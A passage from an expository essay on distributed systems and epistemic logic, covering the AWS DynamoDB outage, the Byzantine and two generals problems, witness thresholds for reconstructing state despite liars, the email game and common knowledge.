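4. At about the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced plan 150 with plan 100.
5. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted plan 100. This left the main address with no machines behind it, and the software in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

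Engineers had to repair the records by hand. By then the failure had spread to other services.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | The main record becomes empty and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the DNS records as the cause |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the records, but new virtual machines still fail to start |
| 5:28 am | The system that manages AWS's physical servers has regained contact with all of them |
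| 5:30 am | Some load balancers, which share out traffic, begin to refuse connections |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off the automatic removal of load balancers that fail health checks |
| 1:50 pm | Virtual machines are fully back to normal |
| 2:20 pm | The main disruption ends |

PPC Land's *Amazon outage breaks the internet Snapchat Fortnite banks go dark* reports that the outage affected 142 AWS services, as well as outside companies such as Roblox and Coinbase. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that it affected thousands of sites and apps, including Signal.

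### Healthy machines that looked unhealthy

Most of the later trouble came from systems that treated working machines as unavailable. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and depends on DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. During the DNS failure, leases gradually expired. Virtual machines that were already running kept running normally, but the software would not place new ones on a server without a lease, and customers saw a message about insufficient capacity.

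When DynamoDB came back, the software had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out. Each failed attempt went back into the queue and added to the load. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system to clear the queues.

Something similar happened to the load balancers. AWS brought new virtual machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so health checks failed on equipment that was working. The results alternated between healthy and unhealthy, which overloaded the checking system and caused more capacity to be removed automatically. The connection errors ended when engineers stopped the system from acting on the checks. A false suspicion can only delay a decision in Chandra and Toueg's protocols, but here it took working machines out of service when customers needed them.

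### What better knowledge would have changed

The first Enactor's check was correct when it was made but out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. More accurate clocks would not have prevented the outage, and the Enactor did not need a fuller picture of the system. A standard remedy is to make the check part of the change, so that the directory accepts a plan only if it is newer than the one already there. Plan 100 could not then have replaced plan 150, however late it arrived. AWS promises to fix the fault but does not say how.

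If the second Enactor had known that the first was still using plan 100, it could have left that plan in place. DynamoDB would then have had an old address record, which is probably much better than an empty one. But an Enactor that does not answer may be slow or may have failed, and a clean-up that always waited for it might never finish.

Faster diagnosis would have helped, since leases were expiring during the 50 minutes engineers took to find the cause. But almost 12 hours of the outage came after they restored the records. The Pragmatic Engineer criticizes AWS for not explaining why recovery took so long, though AWS does say it had no established procedure for recovering the leases.

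The most valuable missing knowledge was about the software, which already contained the fault before that night. An engineer who had noticed it could have prevented the outage without knowing anything about the state of the system at 11:48 pm. In Laplace's terms, this was ignorance of the laws rather than the data.

AWS also plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks. The limit would reduce the harm from mistaken checks without making the checks more accurate.

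AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-information system if that system failed to respond. During the outage the system responded, but with invalid answers, which is closer to a Byzantine fault than to a crash. The support site accepted them and locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

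## False reports: reconstructing a state when some witnesses lie

A computer that stops responding leaves the others uninformed, but one that gives false answers can mislead them. It can also give different answers to different computers. This is called a Byzantine fault, and it doesn't require malice. For example, a damaged sensor may put a voltage on a wire about halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, so that one processor reads a 0 and another reads a 1.

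### Three generals and one traitor

The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, published in 1982. Several divisions of an army surround a city, and a commander sends the lieutenants an order by messenger. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
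- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant follows the order the commander sent.

Three generals cannot do this if one of them may be a traitor. Call the lieutenants Kay and Lou, and consider two situations:

| Traitor | Commander's order to Kay | Commander's order to Lou | What Lou tells Kay the order was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou | attack | attack | retreat |
| Commander | attack | retreat | retreat |

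Kay receives the same messages in both situations, so she must act the same way in both. If Lou is the traitor, she must obey the loyal commander's order to attack, so she must also attack if the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, Lou must retreat whenever the commander orders a retreat, whatever Kay says. When the commander is the traitor, Kay therefore attacks and Lou retreats, although both are loyal. Further messages would not help if the traitor keeps to a consistent story. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often lead to errors, and refer readers to an earlier paper for a rigorous proof.

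Coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If six generals had a method for coping with two traitors, three generals could use it by playing two roles each. A single traitor among the three would corrupt only two roles, so the method would still work. But no method lets three generals cope with one traitor, so the method for six cannot exist.

Four generals can cope with one traitor. The commander sends each of the three lieutenants an order, each lieutenant reports it to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct versions. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they make the same choice. The method extends to more traitors, but the number of messages grows quickly, from 9 for one traitor among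 four generals to 156 for two among seven and 3,609 for three among ten.

The method also requires that a general can detect when a message is missing, which is impossible in an asynchronous system.

Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem much easier. If Lou claims that the commander ordered a retreat, Kay can ask to see the signed order. If the commander is loyal and ordered an attack, Lou has no signed retreat order to show. If the commander signed two different orders, Kay and Lou can show them to each other and follow a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating when orders conflict. With signatures, Lamport and colleagues' algorithm works for any number of traitors.

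### Agreeing on a falsehood

A signature proves who made a statement, but not that the statement is true. Suppose only one general can see the north gate, and he reports 500 defenders there when there are 5,000. The loyal generals can all agree to use the same figure, but it will be wrong. Lamport and colleagues note that their methods guarantee only that all working processors use the same input, so an important input should come from several separate devices, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system.

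Two experiments from 2026 tested whether language models can reach this kind of agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran hundreds of simulated games in which agents had to settle on a single number. Every agent could message every other, and none had a reason to prefer a particular number. Agreement was unreliable even when all the agents were honest, and larger groups did worse. A few malicious agents reduced success further. Most failures came from timeouts and stalled discussions, not from malicious agents subtly corrupting the result.

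In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), malicious agents had instructions to split the honest ones into groups by pulling them in opposite directions. The honest agents were likely to agree when there were at most four malicious agents, the range in which theory guarantees agreement, and less likely to agree when there were more. Success in both games meant ending with the same number, and there was no true value for it to match. The results therefore indicate how well such agents coordinate, but not how well they can learn the truth from one another.

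### Events that nobody else saw

*Impossibility Results for Byzantine-Tolerant State Observation, Synchronization, and Graph Computation Problems* (Kshemkalyani and Misra, 2025) proves that a single lying process in an asynchronous system can prevent the others from reliably recording a snapshot of the global state. It proves the same for nine other standard tasks, including detecting deadlocks and delivering messages in causal order.

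Some events take place inside one process, and nothing elsewhere in the system confirms them. Suppose a bank branch sends the other branches no message when a customer withdraws $50 in cash. If the branch is dishonest, it can leave the withdrawal out of its records or invent one, and the other branches receive the same messages either way.

Other processes also can't see when a process records its own state for a snapshot. A dishonest process can claim to have recorded its state, keep receiving messages, and record it only afterward. The snapshot may then show a message as received but not sent, an error the marker algorithm prevents when every process follows the rules.

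Kshemkalyani and Misra acknowledge that some of their results may not be very surprising. They require the record to be correct for every process, including the liar, which is a demanding requirement if the liar is the only source of information about itself. Their theorem does not rule out honest processes learning about one another.

A liar can also hide the connection between events at two honest processes. Suppose Leeds writes to York, and York writes to Bristol. Leeds could have influenced what Bristol received only if York read the message from Leeds before writing its own. Only York has a record of the order, and it can report either one.

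*Byzantine-tolerant detection of causality* (Misra and Kshemkalyani, 2025) examines possible remedies. Sending every message to everyone, with a protocol that ensures all honest processes receive the same messages, can prevent a liar from inventing a message but not from hiding that it has read one. Cryptography has the same limitation, since York's signature shows that it wrote to Bristol but not what it had read by then. Even if Bristol knew that York was dishonest, it would not know which order is true.

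Honest processes can reliably detect a causal connection if it runs through a chain of honest processes, whether messages go privately between two processes or to everyone. However, they generally cannot determine whether every process in a particular chain is honest.

If processes in an asynchronous system can only crash, they can determine causal order, because the survivors' records of past messages remain true, but they cannot guarantee agreement on a decision. Misra and Kshemkalyani show that if processes can lie, determining causal order becomes the harder problem. A device that identified every liar would be enough to reach agreement, but it would not recover what the liars had hidden.

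### Four copies of every process

Misra and Kshemkalyani (2023), in *Detecting Causality in the Presence of Byzantine Processes*, found a way to determine causal order in a synchronous system, where message delays and the relative speeds of processes have known limits. They replace each process with 3t + 1 copies, of which at most t may be faulty, and count an event only if at least t + 1 copies report it identically. With t = 1, one faulty copy among the four can neither invent an event nor hide one that the other three report.

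Known time limits alone would not be enough, because a process can lie about a private event even if every message arrives promptly. The copies make the event less private because they start in the same state and handle the same messages in the same order, so all the honest copies go through the same events. However, this turns a single message between two processes into at least 16 messages between their copies.

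An extended version of the paper, *Detecting causality in the presence of Byzantine processes* (2024), adds a method that needs fewer resources because it uses cryptography instead of copies. It works if at least two processes are honest, but it covers only the sending and receiving of messages, because a process can always lie about its private events. It also assumes that processes communicate only through the official channels. If two liars communicate outside those channels, the honest processes may miss a causal connection that passes through the liars. The method with copies avoids this problem and also works in partially synchronous systems, where the time limits hold only part of the time.

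Copying a process works for events that follow from its program and the messages it receives, but not for observations of the outside world. If four computers read the same faulty thermometer, they will all record the same error.

### How many witnesses each fact needs

Reconstructing facts about the outside world depends on how many processes independently observed each one. In *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026) calculate how many are necessary in an asynchronous system with at most t faulty processes. In their model, a state is a set of facts, and each process starts with the facts it has witnessed. Every honest process must end up with the complete set and nothing false.

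Each fact needs at least t + 1 witnesses if faulty processes only crash, and at least 2t + 1 if they can lie. These numbers are also sufficient, and they include any faulty witnesses.

When at most one process can crash, two witnesses are enough to preserve a fact, because at least one of them survives to report it. A process that waits for reports from all but one of the processes, counting its own, will have a report from at least one of the two. If only one process witnesses the fact and it crashes before telling anyone, the rest receive the same messages as if the fact had never existed.

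Lying makes two witnesses insufficient. Imagine five clerks, Ada, Bill, Cora, Dan and Eve, who watch different gates of a depot. Each must compile a complete list of the lorries that arrived. Every lorry passed at least two clerks, and at most one clerk is lying. Ada reports a blue lorry, Bill a green one and Cora a red one, while Dan and Eve both report a white one. At least three situations would produce these reports:

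| Liar | Lorries that arrived | What the liar saw | What the liar reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | white, red, blue | red, blue | green |
| Ada | white, red, green | red, green | blue |
| Cora | white, blue, green | blue, green | red |

In each situation, every lorry passed exactly two clerks. Dan and Eve, who are honest in all three, cannot tell which lorry is invented. If Ada is honest, she can rule out only the situation in which she is the liar, and the two remaining situations differ on the red and green lorries. More questions will not settle the matter, because the liar can answer exactly as an honest clerk who had seen the invented lorry would. An extremely intelligent clerk would have the same difficulty. She might think to look for tyre marks, but that would amount to finding another witness.

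Now suppose every lorry passed at least three clerks. At most one clerk lies, so at least two honest clerks report each real lorry, and only the liar reports an invented one. The clerks can therefore accept every lorry that at least two of them report. The same reasoning works for up to t liars if each fact has at least 2t + 1 witnesses, since at least t + 1 honest witnesses report a real fact and at most t liars report an invented one.

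The clerks also have to know when to stop waiting, since a missing report may be slow or may never come. Suppose four of the five have reported and only one of them mentions a red lorry. If the lorry is real, at least two honest clerks saw it, and only one has reported it, so the missing clerk must be the other. If the lorry is invented, the clerk who reported it is the liar, so the missing clerk is honest. In both cases, an honest clerk's report will eventually arrive, so it is safe to wait. If no reported lorry is in doubt, the clerks can stop waiting. They never need to find out whether the missing clerk has failed, so the method does not conflict with Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's theorem.

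Unforgeable evidence would not reduce the requirement in an asynchronous system. Suppose lorry drivers give a signed note to every clerk they pass, so no clerk can invent one. If only Ada and Bill have notes from the red lorry, Bill may hide his while Ada's report is delayed. The others cannot wait indefinitely for Ada, because she may be the faulty clerk and never answer, so they will finish their reconstruction without the red lorry. If reports had a known time limit, Ada's note would arrive in time, and two witnesses would be enough.

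The thresholds for agreeing on an order and for establishing facts are easy to confuse:

| Greatest number of faulty participants | Generals needed to agree on an unsigned order | Witnesses per fact, if faulty ones only crash | Witnesses per fact, if they may lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 11 |

An outsider may want only a verdict, such as whether a network has elected a single leader. A process can refute the claim that there is a single leader once it knows of two elections, but it needs the complete set of events to confirm it, because a missing event might be the election of a second leader. The outsider also needs t + 1 matching verdicts, since up to t of them may be lies.

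### The missing price

Rodríguez and colleagues apply their result to Chainlink, a network that supplies prices and other outside information to programs on a blockchain. The network has 3f + 1 computers, of which up to f may be dishonest. Each submits a signed price observation. One computer, the leader, combines at least 2f + 1 observations into a report, which becomes final when f + 1 computers have endorsed it. The network then publishes only the median.

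Suppose f = 1, the leader is dishonest, and the three honest computers observe prices of $1,980, $2,000 and $2,020. A report containing those three observations would have a median of $2,000. The leader can instead leave out $1,980 and add its own false observation of $5,000, which raises the median to $2,020. This looks reasonable because an honest computer did observe that price.

A security analysis that Rodríguez and colleagues cite found that a dishonest leader could shift the reported price of the cryptocurrency Ether by up to 8.47% without leaving a detectable trace. The computer that observed $1,980 may know that the report omitted its observation, but an honest leader could also have omitted it if the message arrived late. To check whether the report was fair, an auditor would need the complete set of observations, which the network does not reconstruct because that would be slow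 and expensive. Signatures prevent the leader from changing another computer's observation, and the median limits the effect of a false one, but the leader can still choose which observations to include.

### Why the results do not conflict

Kshemkalyani and Misra prove that one liar can prevent an asynchronous system from recording its state, while Rodríguez and colleagues give a method for reconstructing a state despite liars. The results differ because the liar in the impossibility result takes part in the events that the others want to record, and may be the only witness. The cash withdrawal has one witness within the system, but reconstruction with one liar (t = 1) requires three.

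In the model with enough witnesses, the faulty processes only observe the system, so they can hide or misreport what they saw but cannot change what happened. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest securing the original observations with signatures, or with logs that accept new entries but don't allow changes to old ones. They also consider a single finished run and treat any information about timing as part of the facts. If several witnesses saw York read its message before it wrote to Bristol, the order would be another fact to collect. Without those witnesses, the order would remain private.

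The possibility result therefore assumes that someone placed enough witnesses in the right positions before the event, which no protocol can guarantee.

### An agent with many informants

For a complete picture of the world, an agent that relies on cameras or human informants needs 2t + 1 witnesses to every fact it does not observe directly, where t is the maximum number of witnesses who may lie. Many facts have fewer. If an ambassador meets a minister alone, only two people witness the conversation, and either may lie about it. A recording would help if the agent could trust the recorder.

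In a large network, each fact can need many witnesses, because t is the number of faulty witnesses in the whole network. Suppose an agent has 100 sensors, each with a 10% chance of being faulty. It should expect about ten faulty sensors, and the chance of more than 20 is less than one in a thousand. Tolerating any 20 faulty sensors would require 41 witnesses for every fact.

This number allows for an opponent who corrupts exactly the sensors that saw a particular event. If faults occur at random and independently, an agent needs far fewer witnesses to get useful evidence. With three sensors per fact, each with a 10% chance of being faulty, the chance that at least two are faulty is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. An agent can often act on a 97% chance that the majority is sound. But if it relies on 1,000 such groups, about 28 of them will probably have a faulty majority, so its picture of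 the world will almost certainly contain gaps or errors.

Faults are often correlated. Rodríguez and colleagues note that monitors in the same place may fail together, and everything they witnessed is then lost. Three cameras with the same software bug may all miss the same intruder, and three informants may all be repeating one rumour. The agent cannot work out from the reports alone how many of its sources are faulty. If it assumes at most one liar and there are two, they can make it accept a false fact by telling the same story.

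Honest sensors also rarely give identical readings, so for a quantity such as temperature, an agent can use the median instead of counting matching reports. If two working thermometers read 11.8 °C and 12.1 °C, the median of three readings will be between them whatever the third one reads. The agent then knows the approximate temperature without knowing which thermometer is faulty.

An agent with too few witnesses to reconstruct the complete state can still establish some facts. If it correctly assumes that at most t sources are faulty, it can accept any fact that t + 1 sources report, because at least one of them is honest. In the example with two witnesses per lorry, the agent can conclude that the white lorry arrived, but the other three remain in doubt.

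## The two generals: knowing what others know

Agents who never lie can still fail to act together if they are unsure what the others know. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The journey takes an hour, and the enemy may capture the messenger.

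Both generals in this problem are honest, and only the messengers are unreliable. The Byzantine generals problem is different because some of its generals are traitors.

Suppose every messenger happens to get through tonight. General Ames sends the message "Attack at dawn", and General Bell receives it. Bell cannot safely attack yet, because Ames doesn't know that her message arrived and so won't risk attacking. Bell sends a confirmation, and Ames receives it. But Bell doesn't know that his confirmation arrived, so he still can't be sure she will attack. If Ames confirms the confirmation, she will have the same doubt about her latest message.

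### Why no number of messages is enough

Halpern and Moses give a proof that no exchange of messages makes the attack safe. Suppose the generals follow fixed rules that determine what each of them does from the messages they have received and the time. The rules are safe if, on every possible night, either both generals attack together or neither does. If no messages arrive, neither attacks. The proof is by induction on the number of messages that arrive before dawn:

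1. If no messages arrive, the generals don't attack.
2. Suppose they never attack when d messages arrive, and consider a night when d + 1 arrive. Say the last to arrive goes from Ames to Bell. Now imagine a night that is the same up to that point, except that the enemy captures this messenger and all later ones. Ames receives exactly the same messages on both nights, so she makes the same decision. Only d messages arrive on the second night, so she doesn't attack. She therefore doesn't attack on the first night either, and since the rules are safe, nor does Bell.

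The generals therefore stay on their hills however many messages arrive. As in Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's theorem about crashes, the possibility of a failure is enough to stop them, even if no failure occurs.

Allowing the generals to attack at different times does not help. Halpern and Moses prove that no rules can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will too, unless the rules keep both from ever attacking.

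### From distributed knowledge to common knowledge

To explain what the generals lack, Halpern and Moses arrange the kinds of knowledge a group can have in a ladder. Write K_A φ for "Ames knows φ" and K_B φ for "Bell knows φ", where φ is any fact. For a group of two, the levels are:

| Level | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge | D φ | Someone with both people's information would know φ |
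| Someone knows | S φ = K_A φ or K_B φ | At least one of them knows φ |
| Everyone knows | E φ = K_A φ and K_B φ | Both know φ |
| Everyone knows, to level k | Eᵏ φ = E(Eᵏ⁻¹ φ) | Both know that both know (and so on, k times) φ |
| Common knowledge | C φ = E φ and E² φ and E³ φ and so on | Every level holds |

Each level implies all those above it in the table. If several processors share one memory and know only what is in it, the levels coincide, because whatever one processor knows, all of them know. The levels differ when each participant has a separate memory. For example, a group of deadlocked computers has distributed knowledge of the deadlock before any one of them knows about it. Detecting the deadlock moves the group to the second level.

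The higher levels can affect what people are able to work out. Suppose two children in a group, Mia and Tom, have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can tell if they are muddy. The children all answer at once. They all say no the first time, but Mia and Tom say yes the second time. Mia reasons that if she were clean, Tom would have seen no mud on anyone else and would have said yes the first time.

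Every child could already see mud, so they all knew that someone was muddy before their father announced it. But without the announcement, Mia and Tom would never have found out that they were muddy themselves. Before their father spoke, Mia thought she might be clean, in which case Tom would have seen no mud. So she didn't know that Tom knew that someone was muddy. The announcement took the children from E to E², and in fact to common knowledge. Telling each child in private would not have worked. With k muddy children, Eᵏ is enough for them to find out, but Eᵏ⁻¹ is not.

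The generals need more than any finite level of shared knowledge. If their rules are safe and Ames attacks, then Bell attacks in every situation compatible with what Ames has observed, so Ames knows that both are attacking. Bell knows it for the same reason. So whenever both attack, both know it. Since this holds in every situation they consider possible, both also know that both know it, and so on without end. A safe attack therefore requires common knowledge of the attack, but each message that arrives adds only one level.

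Under the possible-worlds definition, a fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every situation reachable by a chain of steps, each leading to a situation that one of the people cannot tell apart from the previous one. Suppose the generals have exchanged four messages. Bell, who sent the fourth, cannot tell this night from one on which only three arrived. On that night, Ames could not tell whether only two had arrived. The chain continues down to a night with no messages and no attack, so the attack is not common knowledge.

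Halpern and Moses prove more generally that when delivery is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. For example, if everyone has the same perfect clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, whether or not anyone sends a message. The result also holds if every message is certain to arrive but may take any length of time.

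### A message that takes one or two seconds

Even slight uncertainty about timing prevents common knowledge, including when messages always arrive quickly. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) give the example of a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive. Suppose Ann sends one to Ben, who isn't expecting it. The message has no timestamp, and neither of them sends anything else. Both know how long messages can take.

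| Seconds after sending | What Ann knows by then |
|---|---|
| 2 | Ben has the message |
| 3 | Ben knows that she knows that he has it |
| 4 | Ben knows that she knows that he knows that she knows that he has it |

Ann has to wait two seconds to be sure the message has arrived. When Ben receives it, he can't tell whether she sent it one second ago or two, so he has to wait another second to be sure her two seconds are over. Ann knows the message may have taken two seconds to reach him, so she can't be sure he has finished waiting until three seconds after she sent it. Each further row takes another second by the same reasoning, and common knowledge would require infinitely many rows.

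Each extra row takes as long as the uncertainty about the delay, however long the delay itself is. If Ann and Ben knew that the message took exactly two seconds, its contents would be common knowledge after two seconds. If they were uncertain by a microsecond, they would gain a million rows every second but still never reach the end.

A longer conversation would not help. Suppose each of Ann's messages takes one second and each of Ben's takes two. If the delays were swapped, Ann would notice no difference, and Ben would have the same experiences one second later. Now suppose something became common knowledge at a certain moment in the first case. At that moment in the second case, Ann would know it was common knowledge, but Ben, still a second behind, would not. This is impossible, because a fact cannot be common knowledge for one of them and not for the other.

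Common knowledge therefore has to begin at the same instant for everyone. A perfectly accurate shared clock makes this possible. If Ann writes "sent at noon" in her message, at two seconds past noon it is common knowledge that she sent it. But real clocks always differ slightly, and Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no practical system can gain new common knowledge. People can't either. The muddy children, for example, take slightly different times to hear and understand their father. Gonczarowski and Moses note that by this standard, none of the new ideas in a video meeting are common knowledge when it ends, and a handshake does not make a deal common knowledge.

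Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) point out in *Common knowledge revisited* that any real agent has a finite number of possible states. For such agents, common knowledge is equivalent to Eᵏ for some sufficiently large k. They cannot reach that level either, so the infinite definition is not what makes common knowledge unattainable.

### The general who sees everything

What other agents know is part of the state of the world. In Halpern and Moses's model, a complete record of what everyone has sent, received and observed determines who knows what, so an observer with that record could work out whether the generals have common knowledge. But the observer's knowledge would not by itself give the generals common knowledge.

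Suppose a balloon with a camera shows Ames everything that happens in the valley and in Bell's camp. She sees her messenger arrive and Bell read the letter, so she no longer needs a confirmation. But Bell doesn't know about the balloon. As far as he can tell, Ames doesn't know whether her message reached him, so he will not attack. Ames can predict this, so she will not attack either. She knows every relevant fact, including what Bell does and doesn't know. The attack doesn't happen because Bell doesn't know that she saw him get the message, and she can't change that by learning more herself.

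If Ames sends a messenger to tell Bell about the balloon, she can watch the messenger arrive, but Bell may wonder whether the story is true. If the balloon is already common knowledge between them, one message is enough, because Bell knows as he reads it that Ames is watching. Both can then attack at dawn. So an all-seeing agent that needs partners also needs them to know how much it sees.

### Settling for less

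People and computers do coordinate, so they must be able to manage with less than perfect common knowledge or a looser standard of simultaneity. Fagin and colleagues suggest that it is often reasonable to ignore small differences in timing. If each muddy child takes 8 to 10 milliseconds to understand a question, but nobody hears the other answers before giving their own, the children will still reach the right conclusions. A model in which they all hear the question at once is then good enough, unless they must answer at exactly the same instant.

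Another option is to weaken the definition. Common knowledge satisfies the equation

C φ = E(φ and C φ),

which means that everyone knows both the fact and that it is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses replace "everyone knows" in this equation with something easier to achieve:

| Weaker form | When everyone knows the fact | What is enough to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | Within ε seconds of one another | A broadcast that reaches everyone within ε seconds of one another |
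| Timestamped common knowledge | When their own clock shows a stated time T | Known limits on delays and on differences between clocks |
| Eventual common knowledge | At some time, perhaps a different one for each person | A broadcast that is certain to reach everyone eventually |

If messengers always arrived within an hour, Ames could send the order and attack immediately, and Bell could attack on receiving it. The two attacks would be at most an hour apart, which might be close enough. But none of these weaker forms makes an attack safe when messengers may never arrive.

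The generals can still take a small risk. Halpern and Moses note that, under suitable assumptions about delivery, some rules ensure that if one general attacks, the other very probably will too. For example, Ames could send ten messengers by separate routes, each with a 10% chance of capture, and attack at dawn whatever happens, while Bell attacks if at least one messenger arrives. If the captures are independent, the chance that Ames attacks alone is one in ten billion. The proof by induction shows only that this chance can't be zero.

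### The email game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that even many levels of "everyone knows" may not be nearly as good as common knowledge. Two players have to coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. Here is a version with the generals and invented numbers.

There is a 40% chance that the enemy is weak, and only Ames finds out whether it is. A joint attack on a weak enemy is worth 10 points to each general. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a strong enemy, loses 20 points, and one who stays put gets 0 points. If the enemy is weak, Ames's computer automatically emails Bell's, which automatically confirms, and the computers keep confirming each other's emails until one gets lost. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost. Each general sees how many emails their own computer has sent, then decides whether to attack.

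On average, 99 emails arrive before one is lost, so the generals usually have many levels of knowledge that the enemy is weak. But if both are rational and expect each other to be, they never attack:

1. If Ames's computer has sent nothing, the enemy is strong and she stays put.
2. If Bell's computer has sent nothing, the enemy is almost certainly strong, so he stays put too.
3. If Ames's computer has sent one email and received no reply, either her email or Bell's reply got lost. The chance that it was her email is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 50.3%. In that case Bell's computer has sent nothing, so he is staying put. Even if he would attack in the other case, attacking would cost her about 5 points on average.
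4. If Bell's computer has sent one email and received nothing more, he faces the same odds. It is slightly more likely than not that his email got lost, in which case Ames is in the position described in step 3 and is staying put.

The same reasoning applies after two emails, three, and so on.

If there were no automatic confirmations, the generals could do much better. Suppose Ames's computer sends a single email when the enemy is weak, and Bell attacks if he receives it. Bell then has a 99% chance of joining Ames, and attacking is worth 9.7 points to her on average. When the email arrives, the generals have fewer levels of knowledge than in the email game, but Bell knows that Ames will attack, and she is 99% sure that he will. Economists say there is common p-belief in a fact when everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives at least that probability to everyone's doing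 so, and so on. With a single email that arrives, p is 99%. In the email game, common p-belief that the enemy is weak is impossible for any p above about 50%, because there is always a last email without a reply. High probability at every level is therefore a better approximation to common knowledge than certainty at many levels.

Later work shows that Rubinstein's conclusion depends on who receives the information. *Faulty Communication* finds that the conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing and more than two players. But in *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, instead of one player informing the other, and they can coordinate without common knowledge as long as messages fail rarely enough.

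The philosopher Harvey Lederman rejects the conclusion that rational generals would stay put. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017), he imagines them explaining to their queen that they weren't ready to attack because they had exchanged only seventeen messages. He also cites several experiments on similar problems in which many people take the risk after a limited number of messages. A general who has received four messages can reason that the other has received three, and that any sensible person would attack after three, so it makes sense to attack.

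Lederman thinks the mistake is to assume that the generals have common belief in each other's rationality. Each step of the reasoning in the email game requires another level of this belief. Lederman constructs models in which the generals are rational and have any finite number of these levels, yet attack without common belief that they will. This is a convincing account of how sensible people coordinate. It doesn't contradict Halpern and Moses's proof, which is about plans that cannot fail, because a general who relies on the other's good sense might be wrong.

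### Knowledge at an event instead of an instant

Gonczarowski and Moses think that the traditional definition is wrong to require everyone to know something at the same instant. Their alternative ties each person's knowledge to a local event, meaning one that the person is aware of when it happens. In the example of the slow message, the events are Ann's sending it and Ben's receiving it. For a local event e of Ann's, define

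K_A@e φ = "e happens at some time, and whenever it does, Ann knows φ".

The rest of the ladder is as before, with this in place of ordinary knowledge. Let φ be the fact that Ann sends this message at some time. When she sends it, she knows φ and knows that Ben will know φ when he receives the message. When he receives it, he knows that she knew all this when she sent it. None of these statements depends on whether the message took one second or two, so every level holds, and φ is common knowledge between Ann as she sends the message and Ben as he receives it.

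The two events can be hours apart. If a carrier pigeon always arrives but takes seven or eight hours, the contents of its note are common knowledge in this sense between the sender as the pigeon leaves and the reader as it arrives. The events need only co-occur, meaning that in every possible history either both happen, perhaps at different times, or neither does. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that sending and receiving a message give common knowledge of its contents if and only if the two events co-occur.

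Fagin and colleagues had already described the same condition in 1996, calling it "eventual coordination", and linked it to eventual common knowledge. The main advance in 2024 was to specify the event at which each person has the knowledge. This makes it possible to recover results that depend on common knowledge, including a version of Aumann's theorem about agreement between honest reasoners and results about joint action.

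For example, suppose two generals want to attack at sundown, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, the first learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who always arrives but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. On the old definition, they cannot gain common knowledge that conditions are good until sundown, when it is too late to prepare. On the new definition, the first general has it when the emissary leaves and the second has it when he arrives, so each can start preparing in time.

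In another of Gonczarowski and Moses's examples, the first general has to commit her troops before the message can have reached her ally. This is safe because she knows that it will reach him before his deadline. They prove that in a family of such games, where a failed attack is infinitely bad, the best strategy is to attack once there is common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are good and that both sides can still commit in time.

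The redefinition shows that many joint actions never required exact simultaneity. It does not make exact simultaneity possible or give anyone new information.

It also does not solve Ames and Bell's problem. Ames's sending a message and Bell's receiving it do not co-occur, because the enemy may capture the messenger. For the same reason, Bell's receiving the message and Ames's receiving his confirmation do not co-occur. The proof at the start shows that no other choice of events will give them a safe attack. Gonczarowski and Moses do not regard this as a defect. When messages can get lost, people lose some of the benefits of common knowledge, so a definition that was satisfied anyway would be misleading.

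The generals could coordinate if messengers were reliable in just one direction. Suppose the enemy can capture messengers going from Ames to Bell, but those going back always arrive within an hour. Ames proposes an attack at dawn. If Bell receives the proposal at least an hour before dawn, he replies that he will attack, and does so. Ames attacks only if she receives his reply. She receives it if and only if Bell sends it, so neither general will ever attack alone.

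## Two honest reasoners: agreement without the whole truth

The generals could not safely attack together without common knowledge. Common knowledge also limits disagreement. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two ideal reasoners start from the same assumptions and have common knowledge of each other's estimates, those estimates must be equal, even if they rest on quite different evidence. Such people sometimes combine everything they know by talking until they agree, but they can also agree while each still holds only part of the evidence needed to answer their question.

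### Aumann's theorem

The theorem is about the probability of some event, such as rain tomorrow. It makes three assumptions:

- Common prior: before receiving any private information, both people give each possible situation the same probability.
- Bayesian updating: each person rules out the situations that conflict with what they have observed, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.
- Common knowledge: the two have common knowledge of each other's resulting estimates.

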